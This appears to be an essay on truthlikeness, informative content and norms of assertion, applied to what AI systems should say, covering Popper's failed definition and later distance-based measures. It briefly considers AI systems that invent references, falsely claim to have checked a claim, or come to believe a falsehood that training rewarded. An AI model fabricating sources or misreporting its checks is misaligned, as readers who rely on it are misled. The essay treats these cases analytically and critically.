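# Truthlikeness and informative content as criteria for what an AI should assert

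## What it takes to assert something well: truth, content, probability and closeness

Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is how close a statement, true or false, comes to the whole truth about some question. Informative content is how much a statement rules out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), serious work on truthlikeness began only in the early 1960s, after most philosophers had given up hope of infallible knowledge. If even good scientific theories usually turn out to be false, anyone who believes in scientific progress has to explain how one false theory can be better than another. Both concepts bear on what an AI system should assert, since it often has to answer without being certain.

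A standard for what an AI system should assert has to reward something besides truth. If the only rule were to say nothing false, a system could follow it by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by replying that the number of planets is some number, and it would be useless. The hard part is deciding what else to reward and how much risk of error it is worth.

### Assertion and its norms

An assertion is a statement that a speaker presents as true, and for whose truth others can hold the speaker to account. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) defends a similar account, in which to assert something is to commit to its truth by explicitly presenting it as true. Questions and wishes are not assertions. Neither is "it is raining" in the sentence "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*,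 because someone who says the whole sentence leaves open whether it is raining.

Much of the recent philosophy of assertion concerns when a speaker may assert something. Timothy Williamson gave the debate its present form in 1996 with the schema that one must assert *p* only if *p* has a certain property. For Williamson, the property is that the speaker knows *p*. Rival accounts require that *p* be true, that the speaker have justification for believing it, or only that the speaker believe it. The accounts differ on lucky guesses and sincere mistakes, but none of them requires an answer to be informative. Each has the form "only if", so a speaker who never asserts anything complies with all of them.

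The demand to say something informative comes from a different part of the philosophy of language, Paul Grice's work on conversation. Grice held that conversation runs on maxims, among them to be as informative as required and to say nothing for which one lacks sufficient evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which A asks where John spends the summer and B replies, "Somewhere in Canada." A can infer that B doesn't know where in Canada, because a cooperative speaker who knew more would have said more. The answer is good if B knows only the country, but misleading, though still true, if B knows the town. Grice's maxims include requirements for both accuracy and informativeness, but no rule for weighing one against the other.

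### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed standards for what AI systems say, and began by separating two properties that everyday talk of honesty runs together:

- A system is **truthful** if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true.
- A system is **honest** if, for every statement S, it states S only if it believes S.

A sincere but misinformed system is honest without being truthful. One that states a truth it disbelieves, in the hope of misleading someone, has made a truthful statement dishonestly. (In practice Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, since no system that says much will avoid them all.)

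Both definitions are again "only if" conditions, so a system with no beliefs and no statements meets them trivially, as Evans and colleagues note. They say developers should therefore make it more likely both that whatever the system states is true and that it would state any given truth if asked. They compare these two aims to soundness and completeness in logic. The standard they propose, however, covers only falsehood. It would almost never require a system to disclose anything, and the system could always stay silent. They do want AI systems to be informative and open about the limits of their knowledge, but they think this wider ideal is too vague to enforce. That seems fair for a legal or industry standard, though it leaves informativeness to other pressures. For instance, they expect developers to avoid building systems that add caveats to every claim, because these would irritate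 users. They also note that if evaluators measure truthfulness by dividing the number of falsehoods by the number of claims, a system can easily improve its score by adding obvious truths.

Since nobody has a complete list of what is true, the standard targets "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators would judge how likely a statement is to be false using everything anyone knows about the matter, including what came to light afterwards. They might judge negligence by what other systems built for similar purposes would have said in the same position. Suppose a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have been significantly more truthful, and Evans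 and colleagues count "I don't know" as a more truthful reply. A statement that is more likely true than not can still fail the standard if the system expressed far more confidence than the evidence supported.

Evans and colleagues give several reasons to judge an AI system's statements rather than its beliefs. It is unclear what beliefs, if any, present systems have, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one whose workings nobody can interpret. A system with several components might also say something false without any one component being responsible, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be false. The most interesting reason is that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Better tools for reading a system's beliefs would not help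 there, because its statements would match its beliefs.

Evaluators who judge statements need to understand the subject at least as well as the system does. The common reply "I don't know" is hard to check because it is a statement about the system itself. It is false if the system has the answer, but without a reliable way to look inside the system, evaluators have only indirect evidence of whether it does.

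*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which standard language models associate with assertion. It tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. It also described a speaker who believes the opposite of what their evidence shows, and asked the models what they could say in that position. The models chose what the speaker believes, which in the terms above puts honesty ahead of the evidence. This is weak evidence of how the models behave when they answer real questions. When the same models had to interpret a speaker's words, their judgements did not fit the speaker they had just described, and their written reasoning suggested that they were applying a remembered rule about these paradoxical sentences.

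### Whether language models assert anything

Some philosophers doubt that language models can assert at all. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that a speaker's outputs have a descriptive function, roughly the job of being true or informative, and that the agents who deal with the speaker be able to sanction it. Models trained only to predict text lack the descriptive function. Further training for correctness may supply it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that such models still can't be sanctioned. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) explain that sanction requires listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a poor reputation could damage. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates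 itself after enough complaints. It responds to its record, yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that anyone can punish it. Williams and Bayne take the objections seriously but class chatbots as "proto-asserters", along with toddlers, because chatbots defend, explain and retract their claims to an impressive degree and toddlers also lack some of what full assertion requires.

AI outputs need a standard whether or not models can assert, because people rely on those outputs and somebody chose to deploy the system. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes that in high-stakes domains an AI system should affirm or deny a claim only when it can produce grounds that citizens can inspect and contest. Jülich says the proposal does not depend on whether models can assert, since a person or institution may adopt an output as its own. However, Löhr (2025),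 in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies for people leaves cases in which no person answers for what a chatbot said. If Löhr is right, the case for a standard that applies to the words themselves is stronger.

### Five answers to one question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces truthlikeness with a convenient test case, the number of planets in the solar system. Each *possible answer* gives an exact number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and exactly one of them is true. The true answer has been 8 since astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. A less specific answer, such as "between 7 and 9", is a set of possible answers, and it is true if the set contains the true one. We stop the list at 10 billion to keep the arithmetic finite.

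Suppose a speaker half remembers the news about Pluto. *Credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. The speaker's credence is 0.6 that there are 8 planets, 0.3 that there are 9, and 0.05 each for 7 and 10. The probability of a less specific answer is the sum of the probabilities of the numbers it allows, so "between 7 and 9" gets 0.95. *Content* here is 1 minus probability. *Specificity* is the share of the possible answers that an answer excludes. Truthlikeness requires some measure of distance, and philosophers disagree about which. A simple one averages the distance from the true number over all the numbers an answer allows, so a lower figure means a closer answer.

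| Answer | True? | Probability | Content | Possible answers left open | Average distance from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| "between 7 and 9" | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.67 |
| "9" | no | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| "9 billion" | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | about 9 billion |
| "some number" | yes | 1 | 0 | all | about 5 billion |

Ranking the answers by probability puts "some number" first and "9 billion" last. Ranking them by content exactly reverses this order, by definition. Karl Popper, who began the modern study of truthlikeness, drew bold conclusions from this. A speaker who cared only about probability would give the empty answer "some number", and one who cared only about content would give the absurd answer "9 billion". Ranking by closeness puts "8" first, as anyone would want, but the last column assumes that the true number is 8, and the speaker is not sure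 of that.

Each measure has oddities. Specificity is the same for "8" and "9 billion", since both leave exactly one possibility open. Content depends on whose credences are used to calculate it. An astronomer who is certain that there are 8 planets gives "8" a probability of 1, and so a content of 0, although the answer is no less useful to a child who asks. For a well-informed speaker, content makes sense only relative to the credences of the listener or of someone who has not yet looked into the matter. The average distance depends on where the list ends. If it ran to 20 billion, "some number" would be about 10 billion away on average and would rank below "9 billion". This seems to be a fault in the measure more than in the idea of closeness.

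The example also shows why a false statement can be closer to the truth than a true one. It is true that the number of planets is either less than 9 or greater than 9, and false that it is 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the false statement is arguably closer to the whole truth. A person who believes it is wrong by one planet, while a person who believes only the true statement could be wrong by billions.

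### Why closeness is neither probability nor vagueness

People often confuse closeness to the truth with probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani trace the confusion to two mistakes. The first is to conflate seeming true with being similar to the truth. Probability, in the sense of a reasonable degree of confidence, measures how true a statement seems on the evidence, whereas truthlikeness measures how similar it is to the truth, regardless of the evidence. The second mistake is to conflate being true with being the whole truth. A truth that goes beyond everything a person knows for certain about some matter is less probable than what they already know, but it may well be closer to the whole truth. The whole truth about the matter goes furthest beyond the evidence, so it is the least probable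 of all the truths even though it is the most truthlike.

Closeness to the truth also differs from the degrees of truth that some philosophers attribute to vague statements. Oddie and Cevolani suppose that a man called Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is then clearly false on any good theory of vagueness, but it is very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is a borderline case nearer to the true end of the scale, so it has a higher degree of truth, if there are such degrees, but it is less close to the truth about Alan's height.

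The distinction matters when grading what an AI system says. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. For a clear proposition, the score would be the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", it would represent a looser kind of accuracy. Once the evaluators know Alan's height, "exactly 178 cm" scores 0 and "around 178 cm" presumably scores well, although both give the listener nearly the same picture of Alan. That may be the right result, since only "exactly" commits the speaker to a falsehood. But the scale then mixes probability with closeness, so two equal scores can mean different things.

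### Three questions for any proposal

A standard that rewards only probability favours vague answers such as "some number", while one that rewards only content favours specific answers such as "9 billion", whether or not they are true. A workable standard therefore has to combine truth with content, closeness or both, and set how much each counts.

A speaker who is unsure of the truth can't tell which answer is closest to it, but can work out each answer's *expected truthlikeness*, which is its average closeness to the possible answers, weighted by the speaker's credence in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* shows that this also differs from probability. For people who know that there are 8 planets, "7" has no chance of being true, but its expected truthlikeness is as high as that of any false answer. The half-informed speaker in the example can do the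 same calculation with distance instead of closeness, which gives an expected distance of 0.45 for "8", 0.75 for "9" and 0.85 for "between 7 and 9".

Following the standard may not always be honest. On those figures, "8" is the best answer, but "9" scores higher than "between 7 and 9", so the measure ranks a statement the speaker thinks is probably false above one they are 95% confident in. A speaker who flatly asserted "9" for that reason would be presenting as true something they do not believe. Saying "My guess is 9" commits the speaker to less, provided the listener takes it as a guess.

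## Popper: why an answer that says more is less likely to be true

Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science, held that every scientific theory is a guess and scientists should prefer informative guesses. His argument starts from a result in probability theory that applies to a chatbot's answers as much as to theories in physics.

### The trade-off

Suppose statement A entails statement B, so that B is true whenever A is. B can be true either with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term can't be negative, so A can't be more probable than B. The content of A, 1 − P(A), is therefore at least as great as the content of B, 1 − P(B).

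Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, illustrated this with a weather forecast. "It will rain on Friday and it will be fine on Saturday" says more than either half. Suppose the probability is 0.4 for rain on Friday and 0.7 for a fine Saturday, but rain on Friday would cut the chance of a fine Saturday to 0.5. The probability of the whole forecast is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Content, measured as one minus probability, is 0.6 and 0.3 for the two halves and 0.8 for the whole. The forecast can't be more probable than its less probable half, however the weather on the two days is related.

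If an answer contains ten independent details, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

The result applies only when one statement entails the other, so a long answer about a familiar subject can still be more probable than a short one about an unfamiliar subject. It also assumes that the evidence stays fixed, so a speaker who looks up the forecast can often say more than before at no greater risk of error.

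Popper thought the result trivial and complained that many people still found it paradoxical. He also thought it a mistake to treat probabilities as degrees of rational belief. But the inequality holds for degrees of rational belief too, so it applies to a speaker's credences.

### Why Popper did not want probable theories

Popper thought that knowledge grows when scientists replace their theories with ones that have more content. Theories with more content are less probable, so anyone who wants knowledge to grow can't also want highly probable theories. Newton's mechanics covers both Kepler's planetary orbits and Galileo's falling bodies. Popper counted it as an advance partly because it was logically less probable than either Kepler's or Galileo's theory.

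Popper measured a theory's empirical content by what the theory rules out. "All ravens are black" entails that there is no white raven here now, but not that there is a black one. A theory compatible with every possible observation therefore has no empirical content, however many cases seem to support it.

Popper traced this idea to Vienna in 1919, when he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour, whether a man pushed a child into the water to drown it or died trying to save it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly shifted away from it. Almost nobody had expected this, and Arthur Eddington's observations during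 the 1919 eclipse could have refuted the prediction.

Improbability alone is no merit, since a claim such as "there are 9 billion planets" is also highly improbable. For Popper, high content only makes a theory worth testing. The theory must then survive severe tests, which are attempts to refute it where it seems most likely to fail.

He also offered a measure of severity. Let *h* be the theory, *e* the result it predicts and *b* the background knowledge that nobody is questioning for the moment. Then:

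severity = [P(*e* given *h* and *b*) − P(*e* given *b*)] / [P(*e* given *h* and *b*) + P(*e* given *b*)]

If the theory guarantees a result that otherwise had a probability of 0.01, the severity is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. If the result otherwise had a probability of 0.9, the severity is only 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. Under the same formula, repeating a successful test counts for less each time because the earlier results are now part of the background knowledge.

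Popper's trade-off is not a complete account of what to aim for. It shows that nobody can maximize content and probability at the same time, but not that probability is worthless. The philosopher Isaac Levi later proposed a rule that weighs content against the risk of error.

The other problem is that Popper denied that passing tests ever shows a theory to be true, or even probable. Mayo (2006) objects that his followers recommend severe tests while denying that such tests reliably uncover errors, and calls this a "bait and switch". The objection seems right to us, at least for anyone who has to act on a theory, because it is hard to see why passing a test should reassure them if the test would often miss a mistake.

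### Popper's definition of truthlikeness

Popper wanted interesting truth, and did not think that content could replace truth as an aim. He compared the scientist to a witness in court. A judge who asks for the whole truth wants as much of the relevant truth as the witness can give, and a bad witness offers irrelevant truisms instead. Popper would rather have a bold attempt at an interesting problem, even one that soon proved false, than a string of such truisms. To support this preference, he needed a way to say that a false theory had come closer to the truth.

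He built the definition from the consequences of a theory, meaning everything that it entails. A true theory has only true consequences, but a false one has consequences of both kinds. "It always rains on Sundays" is false, and yet it may entail, correctly, that it rained last Sunday. Popper called the set of a theory's true consequences its truth content, and the set of its false ones its falsity content. Theory A is then closer to the truth than theory B if:

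- A has every true consequence that B has;
- A has no false consequence that B lacks; and
- A improves on B in at least one respect, by having an extra true consequence or by lacking one of B's false ones.

Where both contents can be measured, Popper suggested subtracting the second from the first to get a score.

The definition has some attractive results. The whole truth about a subject ranks closest to the truth. Among true theories, those that entail more rank higher, so a speaker can't do best by saying only "there is some number of planets". Popper wrote that probability "combines truth with lack of content", whereas truthlikeness combines truth with content.

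### The proof that it fails

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that on this definition no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. According to the notes to Oddie (1986), in *Popper on Truthlikeness*, Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but did not publish it. The argument below follows the one Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*.

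Suppose A and B are both false, and someone thinks A is closer to the truth. A must then improve on B in one of two ways.

**A has an extra true consequence.** Call it *t*. B does not entail *t*.

1. A is false, so it has at least one false consequence. Call it *f*.
2. A entails both *t* and *f*, so it entails "*t* and *f*", which is false because *f* is.
3. B does not entail "*t* and *f*", because then it would entail *t*.
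4. A therefore has a false consequence that B lacks, which the definition forbids.

**A lacks one of B's false consequences.** Call that consequence *f*. B entails it and A does not.

1. A is false, so it still has some false consequence. Call it *g*.
2. Take the conditional "if *g* then *f*". In logic, such a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Since *g* is false, the conditional is true.
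3. B entails the conditional, because B entails *f*.
4. A does not entail it. A entails *g*, so if it also entailed "if *g* then *f*", it would entail *f*.
5. A therefore lacks a true consequence that B has, which the definition also forbids.

For example, there are 8 planets, and "there are 9" looks far closer to the truth than "there are 9 billion". But the definition can't rank these two answers, because each has true and false consequences that the other lacks. "There are 9" entails the truth "there are fewer than 100" and the falsehood "there are more than 8 and fewer than 100", and "there are 9 billion" entails neither. "There are 9 billion" entails the falsehood "there are more than 100" and the true conditional "if there are more than 8 planets, there are more than 100", which is true only because there are not more than 8. "There are 9" doesn't entail either of these.

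Neither half of the proof requires B to be false beyond what that half already supposes. This makes the result even worse for Popper, because it means that a false theory can't be closer to the truth than a true one either, even if the true one is an empty truism. Popper wanted to explain how science progresses through a series of false theories, but under his definition no false theory in the series could be closer to the truth than the one before it.

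### Counting only true consequences

One way out is to ignore false consequences and count A as closer to the truth than B if A has all of B's true consequences and at least one more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper was tempted by this view, and that it lets one false theory beat another. Unfortunately, it ranks one false theory above another whenever the first is logically stronger, and only then.

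The reason is another conditional of the kind used in the proof. If we add "they all consist of green cheese" to the false statement "there are 9 planets", the longer statement keeps every true consequence of the shorter one. It also gains a new one, "if there are 9 planets, they all consist of green cheese", which is true because there are not 9 planets. The longer statement therefore counts as closer to the truth. The same holds for any addition that the false statement did not already entail. Philosophers call this the child's play objection, since anyone who knows that a theory is false could improve it by adding whatever came to mind.

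Popper's original idea also fails when the comparison is restricted to a particular problem. *Note on Verisimilitude* examines a later version that counts only consequences bearing on the problem. It proves, under two assumptions, that the theory closer to the truth must still have no false consequences about that problem. The proof again depends on an artificial compound, this time "*a* or not *f*".

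Changing which consequences are counted does not seem to be enough to fix the problem. If closeness to the truth depends only on whether a statement is true and how much it says, then among false statements it depends only on how much they say. "There are 10 planets" and "there are 10 billion planets" say about equally much, so they would have to be about equally close. Adding detail to a false statement can also move it closer to the truth or further away. In Graham Oddie's example, a day is hot, rainy and windy, and someone wrongly says that it is cold. Adding "rainy and windy" brings the statement closer to the truth, while adding "dry and still" takes it further away, although both add the same amount of detail. Most later accounts therefore include some measure of distance between possible answers.

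Popper gave up the definition without much regret. In his 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), he recalled that he had accepted the criticism "within minutes" and wondered why he had not seen the mistake. He thought people could go on using the idea without defining it, for instance to say that Kepler's ellipses were closer to the truth than Copernicus's circles. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls this reaction disappointing.

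Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) points out that people could sensibly call one country richer than another before economists had any index of national wealth. Without that rough notion, nobody could have judged whether an index was any good. Similarly, if a bus leaves at 18.30, we can see without a theory that 18.40 is closer to the truth than 19.00. An informal notion of truthlikeness is probably enough for a historian of science, or for a person comparing two answers. But scoring millions of answers automatically requires a definite formula, and a bad formula will reward the wrong answers.

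### Content as a rule for assertion

Suppose someone asks an AI system for evidence that afternoon naps improve memory. It might reply that several studies suggest they do, or it might invent a reference, complete with author, title, journal, year and page. If the vague reply has a probability of 0.9, its content is 0.1. The invented reference is so specific that it is very unlikely to match a real paper, so its content is almost 1. A rule that rewarded content alone would rank the invented reference above the vague reply.

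A rule of asserting whatever has the most content would rank a fabricated reference above a genuine one that the system remembered well. The system assigns the genuine one a higher probability, so it has less content. Measuring closeness to the truth by counting true consequences does not help, since a reference that is already wrong would count as closer to the truth with each further invented detail. The statement with the most content is a contradiction, which has a probability of 0 and entails everything.

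One response is to deny that falsehoods inform anybody. *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information* (Cevolani 2011) connects truthlikeness with Luciano Floridi's theory that information must be true. On that theory, the invented reference contains no information, whatever its content. This is a reasonable way to use the word, and an evaluator who knows the facts could apply it, but the system has to choose what to assert before it knows for certain which claims are true.

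### A conjecture is not an assertion

A follower of Popper would reply that the objection misunderstands the purpose of content. The theorist chooses the hypothesis most worth discussing and offers it to other people so that they can attack it. Popper said that he was not proposing a criterion for accepting hypotheses. If someone asked him how he knew what he had just said, he would answer, "I do not know: my assertion was merely a guess." He would then invite the questioner to criticise it, and offer to help with any experiment that might refute it.

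Popper calls such an answer an "assertion", but he is describing a conjecture, which a speaker can offer without vouching for its truth or even believing it. He disagreed with the historian Thomas Kuhn's claim that a scientist must believe in a system before trusting it as a guide to research. He thought that Einstein in 1916 and Niels Bohr in 1913 had proposed theories they knew would sooner or later be replaced. A speaker can therefore offer an improbable conjecture honestly, provided that everyone understands that it is a conjecture.

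This reply works well for science, but Popper's own views give reasons why it doesn't excuse the invented reference. He held that the origin of a scientific theory has little to do with whether it is true, but that sources do matter for claims about history. A claim that a certain person published a certain paper in a certain year is historical, so it is fair to ask where the claim came from, and a system that made the paper up has no good answer.

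Popper also valued false conjectures because people learn from refuting them. When Rutherford's students found that a thin sheet of gold sometimes bounced particles back, they refuted the prevailing model of the atom, which led to a better one. The claim that an invented paper exists is extremely easy to refute, which Popper would normally count in its favour, but a reader who searches for the paper and fails to find it learns only that one of countless imaginable papers does not exist.

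The greater difficulty is that Popper's method needs somebody to test conjectures. He thought it desirable for people to criticise their own theories, but not essential, because others could do it for them. Physicists usually have rivals with the skill and motive to do so. But people often ask a chatbot a question to avoid looking up the answer, and they may not know enough to doubt what it tells them. If nobody tests a conjecture, it affects them exactly as an assertion would, and any error in it goes uncorrected.

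### What a speaker owes to readers who do not check

Such a system could at least mark its conjectures. A general notice that it can make mistakes is not enough, because the notice applies equally to its best and worst claims. Popper's own philosophy gives little help in choosing which claims to mark, because he regarded all knowledge as conjecture. But claims differ in how far someone has tested them. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed assessing which tests a hypothesis has withstood instead of discussing its probability. By analogy, an AI system could write "I found this paper in the library catalogue" beside one reference, and "I am giving this from memory and have not checked it" beside another.

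These labels are themselves assertions, and the system has to vouch for them. A false "I checked this" may be worse than a false reference, because it discourages the reader from checking. The labels also create a loophole, because a system that marked everything as a guess, like one that answered "I don't know" to every question, could never be caught in a false assertion. Under a sensible rule, the system would have to vouch for some of what it says.

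A report of tests is useful only if the tests were good, which is why Mayo's objection matters. Suppose that half the references a system produces are genuine. It checks each one by querying itself about whether the paper exists, and the answer is yes for 95% of the genuine references and 85% of the invented ones. The answer is therefore yes for 90% overall, so by Popper's formula the severity of this test is (0.95 − 0.90)/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.03. Now suppose that the system instead searches a catalogue that contains 98% of the genuine papers and returns a false match for 1% of the invented ones. The severity rises to about 0.33, close to the highest value possible when half the references are genuine. "I checked this" would be true in both cases, so the reader needs to know how the check was done. Going further than Popper, we think the reader also needs some idea of how often claims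 that pass the check are wrong.

A system can also make its claims easier to check. Popper thought that no statement is beyond doubt, not even "here is a glass of water", and that testing has to stop at statements that people can easily test if they want to. He also favoured splitting a theory into separate hypotheses, so that when a prediction fails, people can find out which one was wrong. Similarly, if a long answer gives its claims one at a time, each with its supporting passage or calculation, a reader can check the one that matters without checking them all. It might also help to say which claim the answer depends on most, and what would show that claim to be wrong.

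But a claim can look easy to check without anyone checking it. An invented reference is persuasive partly because it resembles one the reader could look up. Making claims checkable therefore does little good unless the system or someone else checks a fair number of them.

For some questions, the reader also has no safe way to test a guess. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a medicine can look it up elsewhere, but can't safely test a guessed dose by taking it. Even a clearly marked guess is a poor answer to such a question, and the system would do better to say only what it can vouch for and where to find the dose.

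## Measuring how close a false answer is to the truth

Popper's definition failed because it depended only on which of a statement's consequences are true and which are false. Pavel Tichý, who helped prove the failure in 1974, proposed basing the definition on how closely one possible situation resembles another, and Risto Hilpinen independently made a similar proposal in 1976. Graham Oddie developed Tichý's version, and Ilkka Niiniluoto worked out its main rival. All these accounts can rank one false answer above another, but they disagree about some true answers and many vague ones.

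### The weather in eight states

Tichý's example describes a day by three traits: hot or cold, rainy or dry, windy or still. This gives eight possible answers to the question of what the day is like. Suppose the day is hot, rainy and windy. An answer's distance from the truth is the number of traits it gets wrong. Three answers get one trait wrong, three get two wrong, and "cold, dry and still" gets all three wrong.

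As in the planets example, the best and worst of these answers have the same content. *On Quantifying Semantic Information* points out that if all eight states are equally probable, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and still" both have a content of 0.875, because each rules out seven of the eight states.

A statement that doesn't settle every trait leaves more than one state open. "Hot and rainy" leaves two, at distances 0 and 1 from the truth. To give the statement a single score, a theory needs a rule for combining the distances of the open states, and most of the disagreement is about this rule.

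Tichý and Oddie average the distances of the open states from the truth. Niiniluoto takes a weighted average of two other quantities, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first is the distance of the nearest open state, divided by 3, the largest possible distance. It is 0 for every true statement and measures how far a false one is from being true. The second is the sum of the distances of all the open states, divided by 12, the total for all eight states. It grows as a statement leaves more states open, especially states far from the truth. The figures below weight the two quantities equally.

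"Hot or rainy" rules out only the two states that are both cold and dry, which are at distances 2 and 3. The distances of the other six states add up to 7, so their average is 7/6, or about 1.17. Niiniluoto's measure gives (0 + 7/12)/2, or about 0.29. Lower figures are better on both measures.

| Statement | True? | States left open | Average distance | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
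| "hot, rainy and windy" | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "hot and rainy" | yes | 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| "hot" | yes | 4 | 1 | 0.17 |
| "hot, rainy and still" | no | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| "hot or rainy" | yes | 6 | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| "hot or cold" | yes | 8 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| "cold" | no | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| "cold and dry" | no | 2 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| "cold, dry and still" | no | 1 | 3 | 0.63 |

Both measures put the false "hot, rainy and still" closer to the truth than the true "hot or rainy". This seems right, because someone who believes the false statement will be wrong only about the wind, while someone who knows only the true one may expect a cold day or a dry one. Both measures also avoid the child's play objection, since adding "dry and still" to the false statement "cold" moves it further from the truth.

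Hilpinen had compared statements by the nearest and furthest states they leave open, and in 1977, before he adopted the sum, Niiniluoto proposed averaging those two distances. But the furthest state is a poor guide to the others. There are 8 planets, and the answer "8, 9, 10 or 1,000" would tie with "8, 998, 999 or 1,000", although most of the numbers in the first answer are nearly right.

### Where the measures disagree

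Popper held that the more informative of two true statements is closer to the truth. Averaging violates this principle. "Hot or dry" is true and leaves six states open, with an average distance of 1.5, the same as the uninformative "hot or cold". "Hot, dry or windy" is less informative than "hot or dry", since it leaves seven states open, but its average distance is smaller, at 10/7, or about 1.43.

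*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (Cevolani and Festa, 2018) makes this verdict look less strange. Of the states that "hot or dry" leaves open, two-thirds are hot, up from half of all states, which points towards the truth. But two-thirds are also dry, which points away from it equally, so the two effects cancel out. Adding "or windy" weakens both effects and adds a small one towards the truth. Cevolani and Festa had set out to rescue Popper's idea by balancing the true information in a statement against the false, but they proved that their measure ranks all statements exactly as averaging does, so it breaks Popper's principle too.

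The verdict is harder to accept when the answer is a range. "Between 4 and 20 planets" has an average distance of about 5.2 from the true number, 8, and "between 8 and 20" has an average of 6. The second answer is more informative because it correctly rules out 4, 5, 6 and 7. A grader who used averaging would still score it lower, only because those four numbers are nearer to 8 than most of the numbers that remain.

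The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends averaging. The false answers "between 10 and 20", "between 11 and 20" and so on up to "20" say more and more while moving away from the truth. Adding "8 or" to each makes it true. The encyclopedia argues that it would be odd if these true answers steadily improved, as Popper's principle implies, while such similar false ones steadily got worse, so the principle should be rejected. This argument has some force against the principle, but averaging does not make the true answers steadily worse either. The average distance rises from 6.4 for "8 or between 10 and 20" to 8.4 for "8 or between 17 and 20", and then falls to 6 for "8 or 20".

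Niiniluoto's measure satisfies Popper's principle. The nearest distance is 0 for every true statement, so only the sum matters when comparing true statements, and ruling out a wrong state always lowers the sum. But this measure also gives some odd results. "Hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" each score 0.29, while "hot and dry, or cold and rainy" scores 0.42. The combination therefore ranks farther from the truth than either part, although every state it allows is already allowed by one of them. In the table, the false "cold" also ties with "hot or cold", which rules nothing out. With slightly less weight on the nearest distance, "cold" would rank closer to the truth.

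Suppose a speaker falsely believes it is cold, then retreats to the weaker statement "cold or still", which is also false. Under averaging, this counts as progress. Cevolani and Festa defend this verdict, arguing that the weaker statement conveys less false information. They report that Niiniluoto disagrees, because the speaker's best guess is no closer to the truth and the statement is now less informative. Both arguments seem reasonable, and examples like this one probably can't settle which is right.

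### Does anything fix the choice?

The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner argue that the main defect of this approach is that, even if everyone agreed on the distances between states, there would be many ways to extend them to statements and "apparently no objective way to decide between them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Scaling alone can change a ranking. If one adds up the raw distances instead of dividing them by 12 and 3, Niiniluoto's measure ranks "cold, dry and still" ahead of "cold and dry", which reverses their order in the table.

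Schurz and Weingartner prefer to repair Popper's method by counting only a statement's relevant consequences, roughly the smallest separate claims it makes. Cevolani and Festa calculate that, on the numerical version of this approach, "hot or dry" scores 1/6 and the weaker "hot, dry or windy" scores 1/9, as Popper would have wanted. But Schurz and Weingartner also had to choose weights for the different consequences, so the complaint about such choices applies to some extent to them too.

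A better answer would be to find general principles that only one measure satisfies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* sets out three that Oddie proposed:

- If all the open states are equally far from the truth, the statement is that far from the truth too.
- Replacing an open state with one at least as close never takes the statement further from the truth.
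- The size of the change depends on nothing except the distances of the two states and the number of states left open.

Only averaging satisfies all three conditions, including versions that give some states more weight than others. Niiniluoto's measure fails the first because it gives "hot, rainy and still" a worse score when "or hot, dry and windy" is added, even though each state has one trait wrong.

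So anyone who accepts Oddie's principles has to average. The price is high for anyone who also wants Popper's principle. Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, showed that the main approaches are compatible "but only just", because combining them brings back the defect that ruined Popper's definition. With averaging, the reasoning is short:

1. Take the empty statement that leaves every state open. Its distance from the truth is the average over all the states. Call this M.
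2. Suppose some wrong state is closer than M. Ruling it out gives a true statement that says more. But taking a below-average number out of a list raises the average, so the new statement is further from the truth.
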